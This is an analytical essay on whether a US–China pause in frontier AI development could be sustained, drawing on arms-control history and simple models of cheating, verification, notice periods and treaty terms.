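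The Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing in September 1961 was obvious without inspectors, but they might have noticed the months of preparation. The United States responded with an underground test within two weeks but did not begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962. That March, President Kennedy complained that a free society could not keep its best scientists on standby for tests that might never happen. An American AI company would have the same trouble retaining idle researchers, while a Chinese state laboratory might find it easier.

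The Washington Naval Treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships and allowed Japan three tons for every five it allowed the United States or Britain. The navies could count one another's battleships well enough, but they then competed in cruisers, which the treaty restricted much less. By 1934, Japan had seized Manchuria and no longer accepted a smaller fleet. It gave the required two years' notice, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japanese engineers had already begun designing the huge Yamato battleships.

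R Street argues that the treaty favoured the country willing to abandon it, because the others had planned their navies around its limits for years. This is only partly fair. The United States had not built all the ships the treaty allowed, so the limits were not the only thing holding its navy back. The limits had also held back Japan, whose economy was far smaller than America's. The treaty saved all its members an expensive race in battleships for more than a decade, and an AI pause that prevented a race for that long would be a very good result.

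With biological weapons, Soviet interests don't seem to have changed at all. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed bad meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. Under the convention, complaints go to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the violation in 1992.

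The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so joining the treaty required it to give up little. The treaty harmed it mainly by giving it false reassurance. Under an AI pause, an honest country would also lose years of work.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted for over half a century, and its roughly 190 members made it permanent in 1995. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea built a bomb. But most members don't want their neighbours to have nuclear weapons, and inspections help reassure them that the neighbours are complying. Members also get help with civilian nuclear power. Above all, the treaty let the superpowers keep their own weapons while stopping others from getting them, so it continued to suit both.

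That makes it a better model for keeping dangerous AI away from third parties than for a halt by the leaders. Fearon suggests that the United States and China may come to share a similar interest in containing AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons. He expects this to be harder than containing nuclear weapons was, because giving scientists wide access to the same tools has enormous benefits.

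### Whether either side would keep its word

McGuire says China has a poor record of keeping arms-control commitments but gives no example. R Street's examples of treaty-breakers are Japan, the Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq. Some evidence does support McGuire's claim. China promised in 1992 to follow international limits on missile exports, and the United States imposed sanctions the next year over missile parts sent to Pakistan. China also says it has tested no nuclear weapons since 1996, but American officials suspect it of small secret tests. However, it joined the chemical weapons ban in 1997 and has accepted regular inspections.

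This mixed record justifies inspections but doesn't show that China would break any agreement it signed. It also includes no treaty that limited the weapons China cared about most, so it is a weak guide to how China would behave under a pause that seriously harmed its interests.

McGuire reports that leading military thinkers in China describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and that they think concessions to Washington helped weaken the Soviet Union. This is an American critic's summary, though it fits the complaints Beijing made in September about containment. Strategists who think this way would be reluctant to sign a pause agreement, but they might keep one that clearly served China.

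They could also point to agreements the United States has left. In 2002, after giving six months' notice, it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it had signed with Moscow thirty years earlier to limit missile defences. Fearon links that withdrawal to Russia's later work on nuclear weapons that missile defences can't stop, such as a long-range torpedo. The United States has also left the Paris climate agreement twice. In 2018 it abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran, even though inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. The Iran deal is probably the worst precedent for an AI pause, because it suggests that a country can pass every inspection and still lose what it was promised.

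A country may lose as much when another openly leaves a pause as when another cheats. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure countries that fear its AI could easily overpower them. It suggests that an agreement among several countries might allow stronger guarantees than an American promise alone.

Export controls complicate any such guarantee, because China would come out of a pause weaker if Washington went on tightening them. Gan's results partly support McGuire's case for maximum pressure, since pressure can give Washington more time to respond. Halving the rate at which knowledge reaches the follower adds about three months to the leader's response time, more than twice as much as halving the growth of the follower's research capacity. But pressure can also weaken Beijing's reason to stay in the pause. If the leader's expected share of control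 after a race rises from 50% to 55%, the follower gains less by cooperating, and the pause lasts 11 months instead of 19.

### Preparing for the end

A government that expects a pause to collapse will keep its research teams together and its chips ready. Its rival will see this, conclude that the government plans to leave the pause, and make the same preparations. Both can then restart quickly, so each has more reason to fear that the other will restart first.

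A simple model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) illustrates how much the head start matters. Suppose winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance, and defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing. If the first country to leave has a 75% chance of winning, leaving is worthwhile only when the risk of catastrophe is below about 11%. If secret preparation raises that chance of winning to 90%, leaving is worthwhile at any risk up to about 26%, so a scare that was only just frightening enough to sustain the pause before would no longer sustain it.

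Disbanding everything isn't safe either. In Gan's example, the pause ends in month 11 instead of month 19 if restarting takes two months, because a cheat has less to fear from a rival that can't respond quickly. The American military likewise wanted to be able to resume testing quickly before it accepted the 1963 test ban.

Governments could reduce this conflict by giving paused teams safety work that keeps their skills current but doesn't involve training new models. They could also keep their chips in monitored data centres that run existing models. Rivals would still suspect some of the safety research, since a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful.

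Fear of restarting the race can also make cheating harder to deter, because the threat to resume becomes less believable. When Gan sets the chance that a race ends in catastrophe at 80%, a leader that discovers cheating does better to keep waiting than to resume. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research. A badly frightened government may therefore be the most eager to sign a pause but the least able to deter its rival from breaking it.

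### Terms that could make a pause last

Negotiators can choose terms that reduce the temptation to leave, though each has a drawback. The simplest is a renewal date. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends five years, followed by a two-year extension if members can't agree on conditions for relaxing the limits. A new organisation would spend the first five years proposing those conditions. However, developers who expect no renewal will spend the last months preparing for the limits to end, and lobbyists will know when to press. Renewal can also be precarious. The United States and Russia extended New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, in 2021, only two days before it was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now lapsed.

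A permanent pause would avoid these deadlines but might be harder to negotiate. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, they are more likely to keep an agreement but also bargain harder over its terms, because the terms will bind them for longer. The United States and China might spend years arguing over a permanent ratio of chips, but they could probably accept an unfair ratio for two years.

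Limits can also tighten in stages as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a training limit would have to fall to a ninth of its original size after two years to hold capability steady. Negotiators could write these reductions into the treaty at the start, but each one would ban work that companies had been allowed to do, so the pause would create new opponents every year. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project instead proposes a "verified slowdown" lasting perhaps a decade, during which companies in several countries would keep improving their models. This would build up less pressure for a sudden restart than a pause, but continued progress would keep shifting the balance of power, and those shifts cause the commitment problem.

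Shared benefits give the weaker side a reason to stay in the pause. The United States could offer China access to chips or to the best existing models, and both could share safety research. Safety research is easier to share, because in Gan's model it extends the pause from 19 months to 26 without making the follower faster. Chips would be more valuable to China but would also help it break out of the pause. If the United States kept the power to cut them off, China would have to trust an American promise that it doubts.

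A notice period gives the other side time to react. Finke recommends four months because companies have built a frontier data centre in about that time. That may be enough against an outsider that is only starting to build, but it is much too long against a country with chips already in place, which could ignore the notice period and begin training the same day, as the Soviet Union did with its bomb tests. The MIRI draft would require a departing country to give up its large clusters, but this deals with the danger only if a government that has decided to leave still obeys the rule.

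Defences built during the pause would reduce the damage if it collapsed. Governments could repair old software and expand vaccine production while attackers' tools were not improving. Governments would have to keep paying for this work as the threat seemed to recede, and if the defences succeeded, voters might decide that the pause was no longer necessary.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* judges that ordinary verification would probably be more stable than chips that enforce the rules themselves. Such chips would block forbidden training runs, and no country could change the rules without the others' digital signatures. This looks like the strongest remedy because a country would need years to replace its chips before it could leave. But if one country secretly found a way around the controls, they would still restrict its rival, whereas under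 ordinary verification both could resume training at once.

### When a short pause is worth having

Durability matters most when the benefits of a pause come late. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and that each year of pause lets researchers lower its eventual probability by three percentage points. Each year then prevents 30 units of expected harm but does 10 by delaying medicines and other benefits, for a net gain of 20. If ending the pause does 30 units of harm, because training suddenly jumps ahead, the pause must last 18 months to break even. If a chaotic ending does 100, it must last five years. If researchers need ten years to make any useful progress, a three-year pause does 60 units of net harm even with the milder ending.

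A government that doubts a pause would last should therefore reject it when most of its value depends on a long halt, and when the government would have to give up something it couldn't quickly recover, such as its chip factories. The doubt should also count heavily if the rival could leave without warning and gain a decisive lead. A government in that position would do better to spend on defences and settle for an incident channel until it could get safer terms.

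Even a short pause is worth having if its benefits outlast it. Safer training methods, repaired software and a register of chips would all still be useful after the agreement collapsed. Scher and colleagues want a much longer halt, but they accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month joint pause spent on safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause cuts it to 7%.

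Those large gains depend on the assumption that whichever country finishes first makes the world safe from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 99% to 79% even after 24 months, because the less careful country carries on. In that case, a short pause would do much more good if both countries adopted the safety methods developed during it and kept using them after training resumed.
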